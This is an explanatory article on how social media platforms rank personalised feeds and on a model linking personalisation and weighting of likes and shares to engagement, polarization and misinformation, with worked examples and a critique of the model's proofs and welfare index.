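# Personalised ranking on social media: engagement, polarization and welfare

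## How a personalised feed is ordered, and what engagement and polarization mean

Personalised ranking means showing different users the same pool of posts in different orders, based on what a platform knows or infers about each person. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all do it, partly because they hold far more posts than anyone could read. Meta, which owns Facebook, says that it personalises the Facebook Feed for more than 2 billion users, and that most of them have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session.

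A post's position in the feed affects whether people read it. People start at the top and stop when they have had enough. They are also more likely to click on an item simply because it is higher up, a habit researchers call position bias. Whoever sets the order therefore strongly influences what people read, including what they read about politics. For more than a decade, researchers and regulators have argued over whether personalising that order drives political camps apart.

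### From a pool of posts to a sorted feed

Platforms differ in the details, but they all follow much the same sequence. They gather candidate posts, predict how the user would react to each, combine the predictions into a score, and sort the posts by it. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, gives a typical example. When someone opens Facebook, the system collects posts from that person's friends, Pages and groups, leaving out those flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Other models then predict what the user will do with each post, such as scroll past it, open it full screen or follow a link out of Facebook. They rely largely on the user's past behaviour, such as how many seconds the user spent on status updates in the past 14 days, or how often the user scrolled quickly past the same friend's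 posts in the past week. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it, with some mixing so that several videos do not appear in a row.

That description contains no formula for the score. X (2026) gives one in the notes to its May release of the code behind For You, its personalised feed. Candidates for that feed come from accounts the user follows and from strangers. To find suitable strangers, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, then estimates the probability that this user will take each of a range of actions on each post. The score is a weighted sum:

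Final score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that push a post down. X has since published the weights themselves. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report, among about sixty predictions.

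This example applies the formula to two users, Ana and Ben, and two posts, an angry one about immigration and a photograph of a dog. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores use only the August weights for likes, replies and reports.

| User and post | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, immigration post | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.127 |
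| Ana, dog photograph | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.115 |
| Ben, immigration post | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.001 | −0.074 |
| Ben, dog photograph | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.115 |

Ana sees the immigration post first, although she is less than half as likely to like it as the dog post, because a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Ben is even more likely than Ana to reply to the immigration post, but the one-in-a-thousand chance that he would report it is enough to push it down his feed.

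The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will do something, such as like or report a post. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for a tiny probability to make any difference. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. JOPR explains that some readers of the code therefore misread it when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

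This calculation is personalised almost entirely through the probabilities. The weights are mostly the same for everyone, though replies get a larger weight on original posts by people whom the user follows and who follow back. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster*, similarly call the predictions a forecasting task and the weights a judgment by the platform. X has changed the weights several times. By Li and Gao's account, the reply weight was 13.5 in the code that the company released in 2023 and had fallen to 5 in the August 2026 figures. By December, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's commentary on each new release. If the example uses that figure and keeps the other two weights and Ana's probabilities the same, the order of her feed reverses, with the dog post scoring 0.161 and the immigration post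 0.147.

X then adjusts the summed score. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, while posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75. Outsiders cannot check that X runs the code it publishes, and releases can be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the company's 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points at which it depended on models, lists or settings that X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The published formula is therefore good evidence of how X builds a feed, but weaker evidence of exactly what any one user sees.

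### Engagement and the advertising business

Engagement means users' clicks, likes, shares and comments on posts, and the time they spend on them. Theorists usually use a narrower definition. In the main model of personalised ranking and polarization, engagement is the number of clicks plus the number of "highlights". A highlight is an active endorsement, such as a like or a share, that a user gives a post after opening it.

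Platforms seek engagement because most of them charge users little or nothing and earn money by selling advertisers space between posts. On X, a final stage of the pipeline inserts advertisements among the ranked posts, so users see more of them when they scroll further or return more often. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed two researchers who had helped to organise what companies know about ranking. One of them, Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, said that ranking by engagement is good for keeping users over the long term and "that's why companies do it". He added that it is not simply bad for users, since people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

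A click is an ambiguous signal, because people click on things they regret as well as things they value. Stray reported that low-quality items such as clickbait often draw high engagement. Platforms know this, and he estimated that none has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. They also use predictions of quality, or of how a user would answer a survey question about the post. When Facebook removed such quality terms from the ranking in a 2019 experiment, people used the platform less. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix that the benefit of keeping the terms took two years to show, which makes them hard to defend inside a company focused on quarterly results. Iyer said engagement is still the dominant term. Advertising therefore gives a platform a reason to want engagement, but the feed that produces the most engagement this week may not produce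 the most over two years.

### Popular, personal or newest first

Three kinds of ordering are easy to confuse. Ranking by popularity gives everyone the same order, with the posts that draw the most engagement at the top, like a bestseller list. Personalised ranking gives each user, or each group of similar users, a separate order. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without predicting what the user will like. Facebook still offers a chronological feed, labelled "Following".

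Personalising a feed and ranking it by engagement are separate choices, though most large platforms do both. A bestseller list ranks by engagement but shows everyone the same order. A personalised feed could rank posts by how likely each user is to call them informative, rather than by engagement.

A chronological feed is not fully neutral, because its content depends on which accounts a person follows. Someone who follows only left-wing accounts will have a left-wing feed in any order. Facebook's version also drops all recommended content. Researchers who switch people from a personalised feed to a chronological one therefore remove the personal predictions, the preference for engaging posts and the posts from strangers at once. If people then behave differently, researchers need further work to tell which of these changes was responsible. Theoretical models avoid this problem by holding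 the pool of posts fixed and changing only the order.

Personalisation is also a matter of degree. Suppose post A has 80 clicks from left-leaning users and 20 from right-leaning users, while post B has 30 from the left and 60 from the right. With one shared ranking, every click counts equally, so everyone sees A first, with 100 clicks to B's 90. With fully separate rankings, only right-leaning clicks count for right-leaning users, so they see B first. A platform could also choose something in between and discount the other side's clicks. At a discount of 10%, right-leaning users still see A first, with a score of 92 to B's 87. Above 20%, they see B first, while the order for left-leaning users stays the same. In the main model, this discount is a parameter, λ, that runs from 0 for one shared ranking to 1 for fully separate ones.

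All real platforms mix the two ingredients, though none has a single dial of this kind. A personalised feed still depends partly on popularity, but whose reactions count varies. Meta says that when many people react well to a post on Instagram, the post rises in a person's feed, and the Facebook system considers both how many of a user's friends liked a post and the user's own history.

### Kinds of polarization

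"Polarization" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from studies that measure different ones.

Consumption polarization is the gap between the average political position of the posts left-leaning users click on and that of the posts right-leaning users click on. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), if left-leaning users' clicks average −0.2 and right-leaning users' clicks average +0.2, the gap is 0.4.

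Ideological extremism is how far a person's stated position, or the content they read, is from the centre. It can move in the opposite direction from the gap between the camps' averages. If both camps divide their clicks evenly between posts at −1 and posts at +1, each camp's average is 0, so there is no gap, yet everything anybody reads is extreme. If a new ranking then gives the left only posts at −0.3 and the right only posts at +0.3, consumption polarization rises from 0 to 0.6, even though every user's reading becomes much more moderate.

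People can change their positions without becoming more polarized. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release on research with nearly 5,000 X users, reports that turning on the For You feed may shift opinions towards more conservative views, and that the shift persists after users return to a chronological feed. This shift would bring the two camps closer together if left-leaning users moved, but push them further apart if right-leaning users did.

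Affective polarization is warmth towards one's own political side combined with dislike of the other. Two people can hold nearly the same views on taxes and still detest each other's party. A feed that shows a user more posts from opponents makes the user's reading more balanced, but if those posts are mostly insults, it may well deepen the dislike.

Perceived polarization is how far apart people believe the two sides are. A feed that favours the loudest partisans can make a country look more divided than it is, even if nobody's opinions change.

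These quantities may influence one another. Years of one-sided reading might harden a person's views, and dislike of the other side might lead people to click only on sources that share their views. But each link needs its own evidence, because people can read an article without believing it, and can change their minds without coming to hate the other side. The models mostly concern what people read, whereas many field experiments measure what people think and feel, so a model can be right about the gap in reading even where an experiment finds no change in attitudes.

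### The claimed trade-off

The claim is that when a platform fits its feed more closely to each user, users engage more, and left-leaning and right-leaning users diverge further in what they read. If so, a platform funded by advertising would have a reason to personalise more than is good for its users or for a democracy.

Theorists have developed this claim in several mathematical models with different assumptions about users and platforms. Other researchers have tested parts of it in simulations, on purpose-built test platforms, and in field experiments that change real users' feeds. Audits and internal research show how working platforms behave, and surveys record what people say they want from a feed. Regulation is another source of evidence, because Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation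 option that does not rely on profiling.

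## A model of two groups and two rankings

The main model behind this claim is in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, *Journal of Public Economics*, 2026). It describes a feedback loop in which users click on posts and like or share some of them, the platform moves the popular posts up, and later users click more on the posts at the top. The platform sets λ, the degree to which each political camp's ranking ignores the other camp's behaviour, and η, the extra popularity that a post gains from a like or a share. The rest of the model is assumptions about how people behave, and some of its results change completely if those assumptions change.

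### What users believe and what they click on

The posts in the model are news items about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. The true answer is a point on a line, θ. Each user starts with an opinion, x, and each item has a position, y, on the same line. Germano and colleagues draw both at random from bell curves centred on the truth, with standard deviation σx for users and σy for items, so most opinions and items are roughly right and a few are far off in either direction. A benchmark, θ̂, divides the line into left and right. In the main results the benchmark equals the truth, so about half of the users and half of the items are on each side.

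In this set-up, an item far from the centre is also far from the truth, so "extreme" and "wrong" mean the same thing. That may be reasonable for vaccines, but it is harder to accept for taxes or immigration, where the two sides disagree about values as well as facts.

Users arrive one at a time, and each clicks on exactly one item. Before clicking, they can tell from the headline which side an item is on, but not how extreme it is. Confirmatory users prefer their own side, exploratory users prefer the other side, and indifferent users choose by the ranking alone. For each type, γ is the pull of the user's own side and 1 − γ is the pull of the other side. The simulations in *Crowding Out the Truth?* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, use 70% confirmatory users with γ = 0.8, 15% exploratory users with γ = 0.4 and 15% indifferent users with γ = 0.5, so the average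 pull of a user's own side is about 0.7.

All items on one side look alike before the click, so they share that side's pull equally. Without any ranking, the chance φ of clicking on a particular item would be:

φ = γ ÷ (number of items on the user's own side), if the item is on that side

φ = (1 − γ) ÷ (number of items on the other side), if it is not

Position bias then tilts the choice towards the top of the list. With M items in total, and an item in place r (where 1 is the top), the 2026 formula is:

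Chance of clicking the item = β^((M − r)/M) × φ ÷ (sum of the same product over all M items)

The parameter β lies between 1 and 2. If β were 1, position in the ranking would not affect clicks. As β increases, more clicks go to the top.

The evidence for these two habits is fairly broad, but little of it comes from social media feeds. For like-minded clicking, Germano and colleagues cite research on newspapers, web searches and online news, along with a 2025 study of Facebook by Braghieri and colleagues. For position bias, they rely mainly on research into search results and other ordered lists, and a β estimated from such lists may not be right for Facebook.

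The assumption that users cannot see how extreme an item is before they open it is more doubtful, because a headline often reveals an item's tone as well as its side. If moderate users could recognise extreme items and skip them, a high position would bring those items fewer clicks than the formula implies.

### Who likes and shares

Once a user has opened an item, the user sees its exact position and may highlight it. The model sets two conditions. The item must be close to the user's own opinion, within half a standard deviation (σx/2) on either side. The user must also be an "active" type, someone who likes and shares things at all, and the chance of being active rises with the user's distance from the centre:

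Chance of being active = 1 − exp[−(1/2α) × ((x − θ̂)/σx)^(2α)]

The parameter α controls how sharply a user's chance of being active rises with distance from the centre. It is set to 4 in the simulations, which makes the rise very steep. The chance is 0.05% for a user half a standard deviation from the centre, 12% at one standard deviation and 96% at one and a half. About two-thirds of users are within one standard deviation of the centre, so most people in these simulations almost never like or share anything, while nearly everyone at the edges is ready to. Germano and colleagues reported that their results were robust to other parameter values.

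The first condition fits what Braghieri and colleagues found on Facebook. Germano and colleagues report that liberals in that study shared left-leaning content about three times as often as moderate content and almost never shared right-leaning articles, while conservatives did the reverse.

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) is the main evidence for the second condition. It used data on more than 10 million American Facebook users. Germano and colleagues say that the political news people shared formed two humps, one towards each end of the spectrum, while sport, entertainment and travel stories showed no such pattern. They argue that if the humps reflected a large number of extreme users, they would appear in both kinds of news, so extreme users must each be sharing more political stories.

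This inference is plausible but not conclusive, because Bakshy and colleagues measured a story's position by the average political affiliation of the people who shared it. A political story that only one camp shares lands towards one end, even if that camp's extreme members are no more active than the rest, while a football story that both camps share lands in the middle, no matter who shares most. Some of the two-humped pattern could therefore come from the first condition, that people share like-minded news.

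Other studies strengthen the case. According to Germano and colleagues, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) found U-shaped patterns of activity for several kinds of engagement on Facebook, with a deeper U for some kinds than for others. Braghieri and colleagues found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as other articles to reach at least 100 shares.

The model assumes that extreme users are more active but does not explain why. Germano and colleagues suggest that these users may see higher stakes, feel that mainstream discussion leaves out their views, or overestimate how much they learn from sources that repeat one another. The model's results depend on this pattern, whatever its cause. In the "flat" version of the model, every user has the same chance of being active, and some of the main results are reversed.

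### Two rankings joined by λ

The platform keeps a running popularity score for each item and puts the highest score at the top. With personalisation it keeps two scores per item, one for the left-leaning group's ranking and one for the right-leaning group's. Each new user adds to both:

| What the user does | Added in the user's own group's ranking | Added in the other group's ranking |
|---|---|---|
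| Clicks on the item | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Clicks on it and highlights it | 1 + η | (1 − λ)(1 + η) |

For example, if λ is 0.5 and η is 3, a right-leaning user who opens and shares an item adds 4 to its score on the right and 2 to its score on the left.

Personalisation in this model is coarse. The platform needs to know only which side a user is on, which it might infer from browsing history, and it treats everyone on that side alike. Even with fully separate rankings (λ = 1), a mild conservative and a fierce one see the same ranking. The platform also counts past reactions, whereas X's published code predicts what each individual will do next. The model therefore captures the effect of learning from like-minded people, but not from a user's own history.

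Older versions of the paper define λ the other way round. In the 2022 version and the working paper *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025), λ = 1 means one shared ranking and λ = 0 means fully separate ones. The 2026 article reverses the scale, but two statements in it still use the old one. The sentence that begins "Decreasing λ makes the rankings of the two groups increasingly less correlated" should now begin with "Increasing", and a proof still contains the remark that there is a single ranking "since λ = 1".

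### How the model measures its outcomes

Germano and colleagues track three quantities, which they later combine into a welfare index. In these formulas N is the number of users and y(n) is the position of the item that user n clicked on:

Engagement = total clicks + total highlights

Misinformation = (1/N) × Σ |y(n) − θ|

Polarization = (1/N) × |Σ y(n) over right-leaning users − Σ y(n) over left-leaning users|

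Every user clicks exactly once, so engagement can rise only if users highlight more. The model doesn't allow a better-fitted feed to keep people scrolling longer or bring them back the next day, which are the effects a platform that sells advertising cares about most.

Misinformation here means the average distance between what people read and the truth, so an item can add to it without containing a false statement. An honest but unlucky estimate counts as much as a lie that is equally far from the truth.

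The polarization formula is a version of consumption polarization with a different scale. It divides by the total number of users rather than the number in each group, so with two equal groups it gives half the gap between the groups' averages. The simulated values seem to use the full gap instead. Items in the simulations have a standard deviation of 3, so they are on average about 2.4 from the centre. With 70% of clicks going to a user's own side, the groups' averages should be about 1.9 apart. The simulated value is 1.8, whereas the printed formula would give about 0.9.

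None of the three quantities measures what users believe after reading, so inferring any effect on opinions requires a further assumption, for example that users' opinions move at least a little towards what they read.

### A worked example with two items

This illustration uses invented numbers and gives highlights no extra weight (η = 0), so only clicks affect the ranking. One item is left-wing, at −1, and the other is right-wing, at +1. The truth is at 0, and the two groups of users are equal in size. Users favour their own side by 0.7 to 0.3, and the top place multiplies an item's pull by 1.5. Users highlight half of the like-minded items they open and none of the others.

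If everyone sees the left item at the top, its pull on left-leaning users is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, against 0.3 for the right item, so they click on the left item 1.05/1.35 = 78% of the time. For right-leaning users, the left item has a pull of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, against 0.7 for the right item, so they click on the right item 0.7/1.15 = 61% of the time. If each group instead sees its own side's item at the top, both groups click on their own side's item 78% of the time.

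| | One shared order | Separate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users' like-minded clicks | 78% | 78% |
| Right-leaning users' like-minded clicks | 61% | 78% |
| Average | 69% | 78% |
| Engagement per user | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Polarization (printed formula) | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Misinformation | 1 | 1 |

Separate orders raise engagement by 3% and polarization by 44%, in both cases because right-leaning users click on their own side more often. The increases differ so much partly because of how the model defines the two measures. Engagement includes one guaranteed click per user, which personalisation cannot change. Highlights alone rise by 12%, from 0.35 to 0.39 per user. Polarization depends on the difference between like-minded clicks and other clicks, so each click that switches sides counts twice. The percentages are therefore not a forecast that platforms would gain little while societies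 would lose a lot.

Misinformation does not change, because both items are equally far from the truth. A right-leaning user who switches from the left item to the right one reads something just as inaccurate.

The example also shows that a positive λ is not enough to produce separate orders. Suppose again that both groups see the left item first. In the right-leaning group's ranking, the left item gains 0.39 from the average right-leaning user and 0.78(1 − λ) from the average left-leaning user. The right item gains 0.61 and 0.22(1 − λ). The left item therefore stays on top if

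0.39 + 0.78(1 − λ) > 0.61 + 0.22(1 − λ)

This is true for any λ below about 0.61. Right-leaning users click more on the right-leaning item, but left-leaning users favour the left-leaning one so strongly that their clicks outweigh this even when given less weight.

Now suppose each group already sees its own item first. In the right-leaning group's ranking, the right item gains 0.78 + 0.22(1 − λ) and the left item gains 0.22 + 0.78(1 − λ). The right item stays ahead at any λ above 0.

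When λ is between 0 and 0.61, either arrangement can persist, and which one users get depends on the platform's history. A platform that begins with a shared order could raise λ to 0.5 without lasting effect. If it raised λ above 0.61, the right item would gradually catch up in the right-leaning group's ranking and the two groups' orders would split, and lowering λ to 0.3 afterwards would not bring them back together.

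Early luck matters in a similar way when both items are new. If λ is small, the two rankings are almost identical and can disagree only while the items are nearly level, so a shared order is more likely. A real feed has far more than two posts, and new ones keep arriving, so the changes would probably be gradual rather than sharp. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that doubling personalisation doubles its effect.

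### What more personalisation does

Germano and colleagues state that, for any weight on highlights, a higher λ raises both engagement and polarization. As in the example, the two groups' rankings have less in common as λ rises, and each group finds more items from its own side near the top. Because of position bias, each group then clicks on more like-minded items, and the groups' averages move apart.

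Personalisation raises engagement because it improves the match between users and items, and users highlight only items close to their own opinions. For a right-leaning user, those items are usually on the right, so clicking more on the right gives that user more to like or share. Engagement rises whether extreme users are more active or everyone is equally active, since both versions of the model require a highlighted item to be close to the user's opinion.

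Misinformation hardly changes because personalisation mostly swaps clicks between the groups. A right-leaning user clicks on a right-wing item instead of a left-wing one, and a left-leaning user does the reverse. If the two items are about equally far from the centre, the average distance from the truth stays about the same. Neither group reads worse information, but each reads errors that lean in its own direction. The groups could therefore drift apart with no change in the misinformation measure.

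Simulations by Germano and colleagues support all three results. They ran the model 4,000 times, each with a new set of 20 items and 100,000 users, and recorded the last 2,000 clicks of each run so that the starting order would not affect the averages. More personalisation increased engagement and polarization at every weight on highlights, and its effect on engagement was stronger when all users were equally active. Misinformation depended only weakly on λ, and only when the weight on highlights was high.

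### What a heavier weight on likes and shares does

A higher η works differently, because it changes which items are popular as well as whose votes count. A share adds nothing to the click before it when η is 0. When η is 100, a click followed by a share counts as much as 101 clicks without one, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the users who like and share.

If those users are mainly at the extremes, they highlight the extreme items that match their opinions, and these items rise. Moderate users, who see only an item's position in the list and which side it is on, then click on these items too. Accurate items remain available but attract few likes and fall down the list, which Germano and colleagues call "crowding out the truth". If all users are equally active, the effect reverses. Most people hold opinions near the centre, so more users agree closely enough with central items to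 highlight them, and these items rise instead.

The simulated averages for a single shared ranking show how much depends on this assumption:

| Who highlights | η | Polarization | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme users more than others | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Extreme users more than others | 100 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Everyone equally | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Everyone equally | 100 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Engagement rises with η in both versions. Polarization and misinformation rise only if extreme users highlight more.

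The proof explains this difference. Let μ(y) be the expected number of highlights per click for an item at position y, before the ranking has any influence, and let μ̄ be the average across items. A small increase in η from 0 moves clicks towards items with above-average μ. The change in engagement is proportional to the average of (1 + μ)(μ − μ̄), which is the variance of μ. A variance cannot be negative, so engagement rises whenever some items attract more highlights than others. The change in misinformation is proportional to the average of |y − θ| × (μ − μ̄), which is a covariance, so misinformation rises if inaccurate items attract more highlights and falls if accurate ones do.

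For the positive case, Germano and colleagues also require items to be no more spread out than users (σy ≤ σx). Very extreme users are active but rare, so an item can be so extreme that hardly anybody agrees with it. If many items were that extreme, a higher η would push them down the ranking.

The table also shows that η and λ increase polarization in different ways. When η goes from 0 to 100, polarization rises by 56% and misinformation by 50%, so the ratio of polarization to misinformation barely changes (from 0.75 to 0.78). Users in the two camps choose their own side about as often as before, but the items they read on each side are further from the centre. A higher λ, by contrast, leaves the items about as extreme and changes who reads them. Measuring only the gap between the camps would not distinguish these two effects, although a platform would have to change different settings to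 undo them.

A heavier weight on highlights also changes what people see of their opponents. A left-leaning user who opens a right-wing item at η = 100 is more likely to find an extreme one. Germano and colleagues link this to sociologist Chris Bail's argument in *Breaking the Social Media Prism* (2021) that social media mute moderates and give people a distorted picture of each other. Perceived polarization could therefore grow even among users who like to read both sides. Germano and colleagues examine surveys from Italy and the United States, taken around a 2018 change to Facebook's ranking, to see whether a higher η has such effects in practice.

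The result for misinformation requires the truth to be close to the benchmark that separates left from right. It still holds if users place that benchmark slightly differently. But Germano and colleagues consider a case in which the truth is at 6 and the benchmark is at 0. Most people's opinions are then near the truth and far from the benchmark, so the well-informed majority counts as extreme and does most of the highlighting. In this case, a higher η brings accurate items to the top faster. Whether likes and shares crowd out the truth therefore depends on whether the people who like and share are further from it than everyone else.

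### How well the proofs hold up

The feedback loop is hard to analyse exactly. Each click changes the ranking, which changes the next click, so the final order depends on chance events early on. Germano and colleagues note that calculating the long-run chances of every possible order is an open problem for more than two items, even without highlights. Their proofs avoid it with an approximation:

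Average rank of an item at position y ≈ ζ0 − ζ1 × π(y)

The term π(y) is the item's expected share of popularity if the ranking did not influence clicks, and ζ0 and ζ1 are positive constants. With many items, π(y) is close to (1 + ημ(y)) ÷ [M(1 + ημ̄)], so an item's place in the list improves linearly with its underlying popularity.

Germano and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Analytis and colleagues that the relationship between average rank and expected popularity is exactly linear for two items. For 20 items, they tested it in 1,000 simulations with 5,000 users each. They sorted the items into 81 narrow bands by position and plotted each band's average rank against its expected popularity. The points lie close to a straight line when η is 1, 20 or 100.

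However, the fitted slope of the line, ζ1, rises from 32.7 when η is 1 to 273.3 when η is 20 and 321.8 when η is 100. The proofs treat ζ1 as fixed while η changes, so they leave out part of η's effect. This probably does not overturn the conclusion. The places in a list of 20 always average 10.5, so a steeper line must move the more popular items up and the less popular ones down, as the proof already predicts. The formulas are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of η's effect on the outcomes, but not to its size.

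The proof for λ has a more serious problem. For each group's ranking, Germano and colleagues replace π(y) with a mixture of the item's popularity in both groups:

[π(own group) + (1 − λ) × π(other group)] ÷ (2 − λ)

If η is 0, both popularity terms and their mixture equal 1/[M(2 − λ)] for every item. This value rises with λ, so the formula moves every item up the ranking at once, which is impossible because one item can move up only if another moves down. The formula also gives left-wing and right-wing items the same place in both rankings, although the two rankings are meant to differ. At higher values of η, the items no longer all get the same place, but the average item still moves up as λ rises.

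The proof therefore does not establish that personalisation raises engagement and polarization, even though the stated result covers every η from 0 upwards. The result still looks sound. The worked example produces it at η = 0 without the approximation, and so do the 2022 simulations, which recalculate the ranking after each click. The plain argument about like-minded items also supports it.

The strength of position bias also differs between versions of the paper. The exponent in the click formula is M − r in the 2022 and 2025 versions, but (M − r)/M in the 2026 article. With the simulation settings of 20 items and β = 1.25, the older formula makes the top place about 69 times as attractive as the bottom one, while the newer formula makes it only 1.24 times as attractive. Yet the 2026 article reports the same simulated averages as the 2022 version, which the newer formula could not have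 produced. Under that formula, even a list ordered from most extreme to most moderate would raise misinformation only from 2.4 to about 2.5, far short of the reported 3.6.

The reported increases in polarization and misinformation thus apply to a feed where the top few posts take most of the clicks. The 2026 proofs, by contrast, approximate the position-bias term with a straight line, which is accurate only if the bias is mild. The same changes in η and λ could have much smaller effects on a platform where users scroll past dozens of posts and open many of them.

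## What the model implies for the welfare of platforms, users and democracies

In the main model, personalisation and a heavier weight on likes and shares both raise engagement, and both do some harm. To weigh the gains against the harms, Germano and colleagues use a single score, the welfare index:

W = ψ × ENG − (1 − ψ) × MIS × POL

ENG, MIS and POL are the model's measures of engagement, misinformation and polarization. The weight ψ runs from 0 to 1. At ψ = 1 only engagement counts, which is roughly the view of a platform funded by advertising. At ψ = 0 only the two harms count. In the 2022 version of the paper, Germano and colleagues called these two cases "platform welfare" and "user welfare". The 2026 article describes the second more modestly, as reflecting the information that users consume.

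### The best settings at the two extremes

The settings that give the highest score depend on who does the liking and sharing:

| Who highlights | Only misinformation and polarization count (ψ near 0) | Only engagement counts (ψ near 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme users more than others | η near 0, no personalisation (λ = 0) | η as high as possible, full personalisation (λ = 1) |
| Everyone equally | η as high as possible, no personalisation (λ = 0) | η as high as possible, full personalisation (λ = 1) |

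Germano and colleagues think the top row describes political news. In that row, the feed that is best for engagement is worst for the other two measures. In the simulations with a shared ranking, the product of average misinformation and average polarization rises from about 4.3 when highlights have no extra weight to about 10.1 when η is 100.

If everyone highlights equally often, the same change in η lowers the product from 4.3 to about 2.2. The platform's interests then conflict with society's only over personalisation, not over highlights. Germano and colleagues suggest that this case describes TripAdvisor, non-political Reddit communities and the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people shared local infection rates and their symptoms. Personalisation still raises polarization here, but few people would worry about it for content such as hotel reviews.

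The results for λ depend partly on the faulty proof described in the previous section, but the 2022 simulations gave the same best settings in all four cases.

### Between the extremes

Most people would put some weight on both engagement and its harms, but the results are much less informative about that case. Germano and colleagues prove nothing about intermediate values of ψ, and the 2022 paper plots the index only at ψ = 0 and ψ = 1.

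The formula implies that if only one setting can change, raising ψ never lowers the best value of that setting. A platform that puts more weight on engagement than society does will therefore choose a λ or η at least as high as society would. The formula alone doesn't show how large the difference is.

Advertisers might narrow this gap, since some may dislike misinformation and polarization. Germano and colleagues accept this, but argue that a platform with any interest in engagement will still choose a higher η than the one that minimises the harms. This claim is too strong, because raising η slightly above 0 adds a little harm as well as a little engagement. If the platform's weight on engagement, ψ, is small enough, its best η is still 0.

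It is tempting to conclude that a moderate degree of personalisation would be a sensible compromise. Misinformation hardly changes with λ, so a middling λ can be best only where

ψ × extra engagement = (1 − ψ) × MIS × extra polarization

for a small increase in λ, and only if engagement gains tail off faster than polarization does beyond that point. Germano and colleagues show which way the two quantities move, but not how quickly. In the earlier example with two items, both rise in a straight line with the share of like-minded clicks, so the best feed is always at one end. If engagement is counted per user, a shared order scores higher when ψ is below 0.8 and separate orders score higher when it is above 0.8. A feed in between is never the single best choice.

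The tipping point of 0.8 also applies only to this example. Scoring the same two items at −2 and +2 instead of −1 and +1 would move it to 0.94 without changing any user's behaviour. The printed formula combines total engagement with average misinformation and polarization, so with 100,000 users the tipping point falls below 0.0001. Setting ψ to 0.5 therefore does not give the two sides equal importance, and using the index to recommend a λ requires first deciding how many likes a given amount of polarization is worth.

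### What the index counts and leaves out

The index multiplies misinformation by polarization, so it is zero whenever either one is zero. This is harmless when there is no misinformation, because everyone then reads the same true value and there is no gap between the camps. It is a problem when there is misinformation but no polarization. If both camps divide their clicks evenly between the two extremes, polarization is zero and the feed gets the same harm score as one in which everybody reads the truth, although everything they read is far from it.

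Multiplying polarization by misinformation also makes the harm from polarization depend on how wrong people are. An extra 0.2 of polarization adds 0.48 to the total harm when misinformation is 2.4 and 0.72 when it is 3.6. That may be reasonable if the worry is that camps will believe opposite falsehoods. It makes less sense for disputes about values, where two well-informed camps can still be bitterly divided. Adding the harms instead would avoid these problems and would not change the best settings at the extremes, because those depend only on whether each harm rises or falls.

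The index does not include users' satisfaction. The closest thing to it is engagement, which is a poor substitute here because moderate users almost never highlight articles. If a new ranking gave an extreme user and a moderate user articles they loved, engagement would reflect almost only the extreme user's satisfaction.

The index is even less closely connected to democracy. The model contains no votes, parties or policies, so Germano and colleagues have to assume that a gap in reading is harmful in itself. It may well be, for example if people who have read opposite errors can no longer agree on basic facts. But the model is symmetrical, and personalisation shifts the two camps' reading by about the same amount in opposite directions. If opinions followed, the middle of the electorate would stay where it was, and a simple majority vote might have the same result. To show harm to democracy,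 a model has to include how elections turn opinions into decisions, as several rival models do.

### Whether the harm is an externality

One objection is that people like reading things they agree with, so a feed that shows them more of these should count as a benefit. One answer from Germano and colleagues is that ψ can cover users' enjoyment as well as the platform's revenue, so anyone who thinks engaging posts make people happy can choose a higher ψ.

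Their other answer is that the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. When η is above 0, the small minority who share extreme articles change what everyone else reads. Germano and colleagues conclude that there is no welfare trade-off when η is 0, because people can then read and enjoy like-minded news without their highlights affecting anyone else.

This is a good argument about highlights, but it doesn't cover personalisation. Germano and colleagues find that a higher λ raises polarization at every η, including 0, and the index counts polarization as a loss. If like-minded reading without highlights harms nobody, the index should not count it as a loss. If it does harm somebody, there is a trade-off even at η = 0, where highlights cannot be the cause.

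Clicks are one candidate, since each click also adds to an item's popularity and changes what later users see. Yet personalisation partly removes this influence. In the two-item example, right-leaning users would choose their own side 70% of the time without ranking. They did so less often than that when all users saw the same order, and more often when each group had its own. Personalisation therefore replaces the influence of opponents with that of allies.

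A stronger case against personalisation would be that one person's one-sided reading may lead to worse laws for everyone, which would be an externality even if that person enjoyed the reading. But this case depends on how reading affects political decisions, which the model leaves out.

### A tax on highlights

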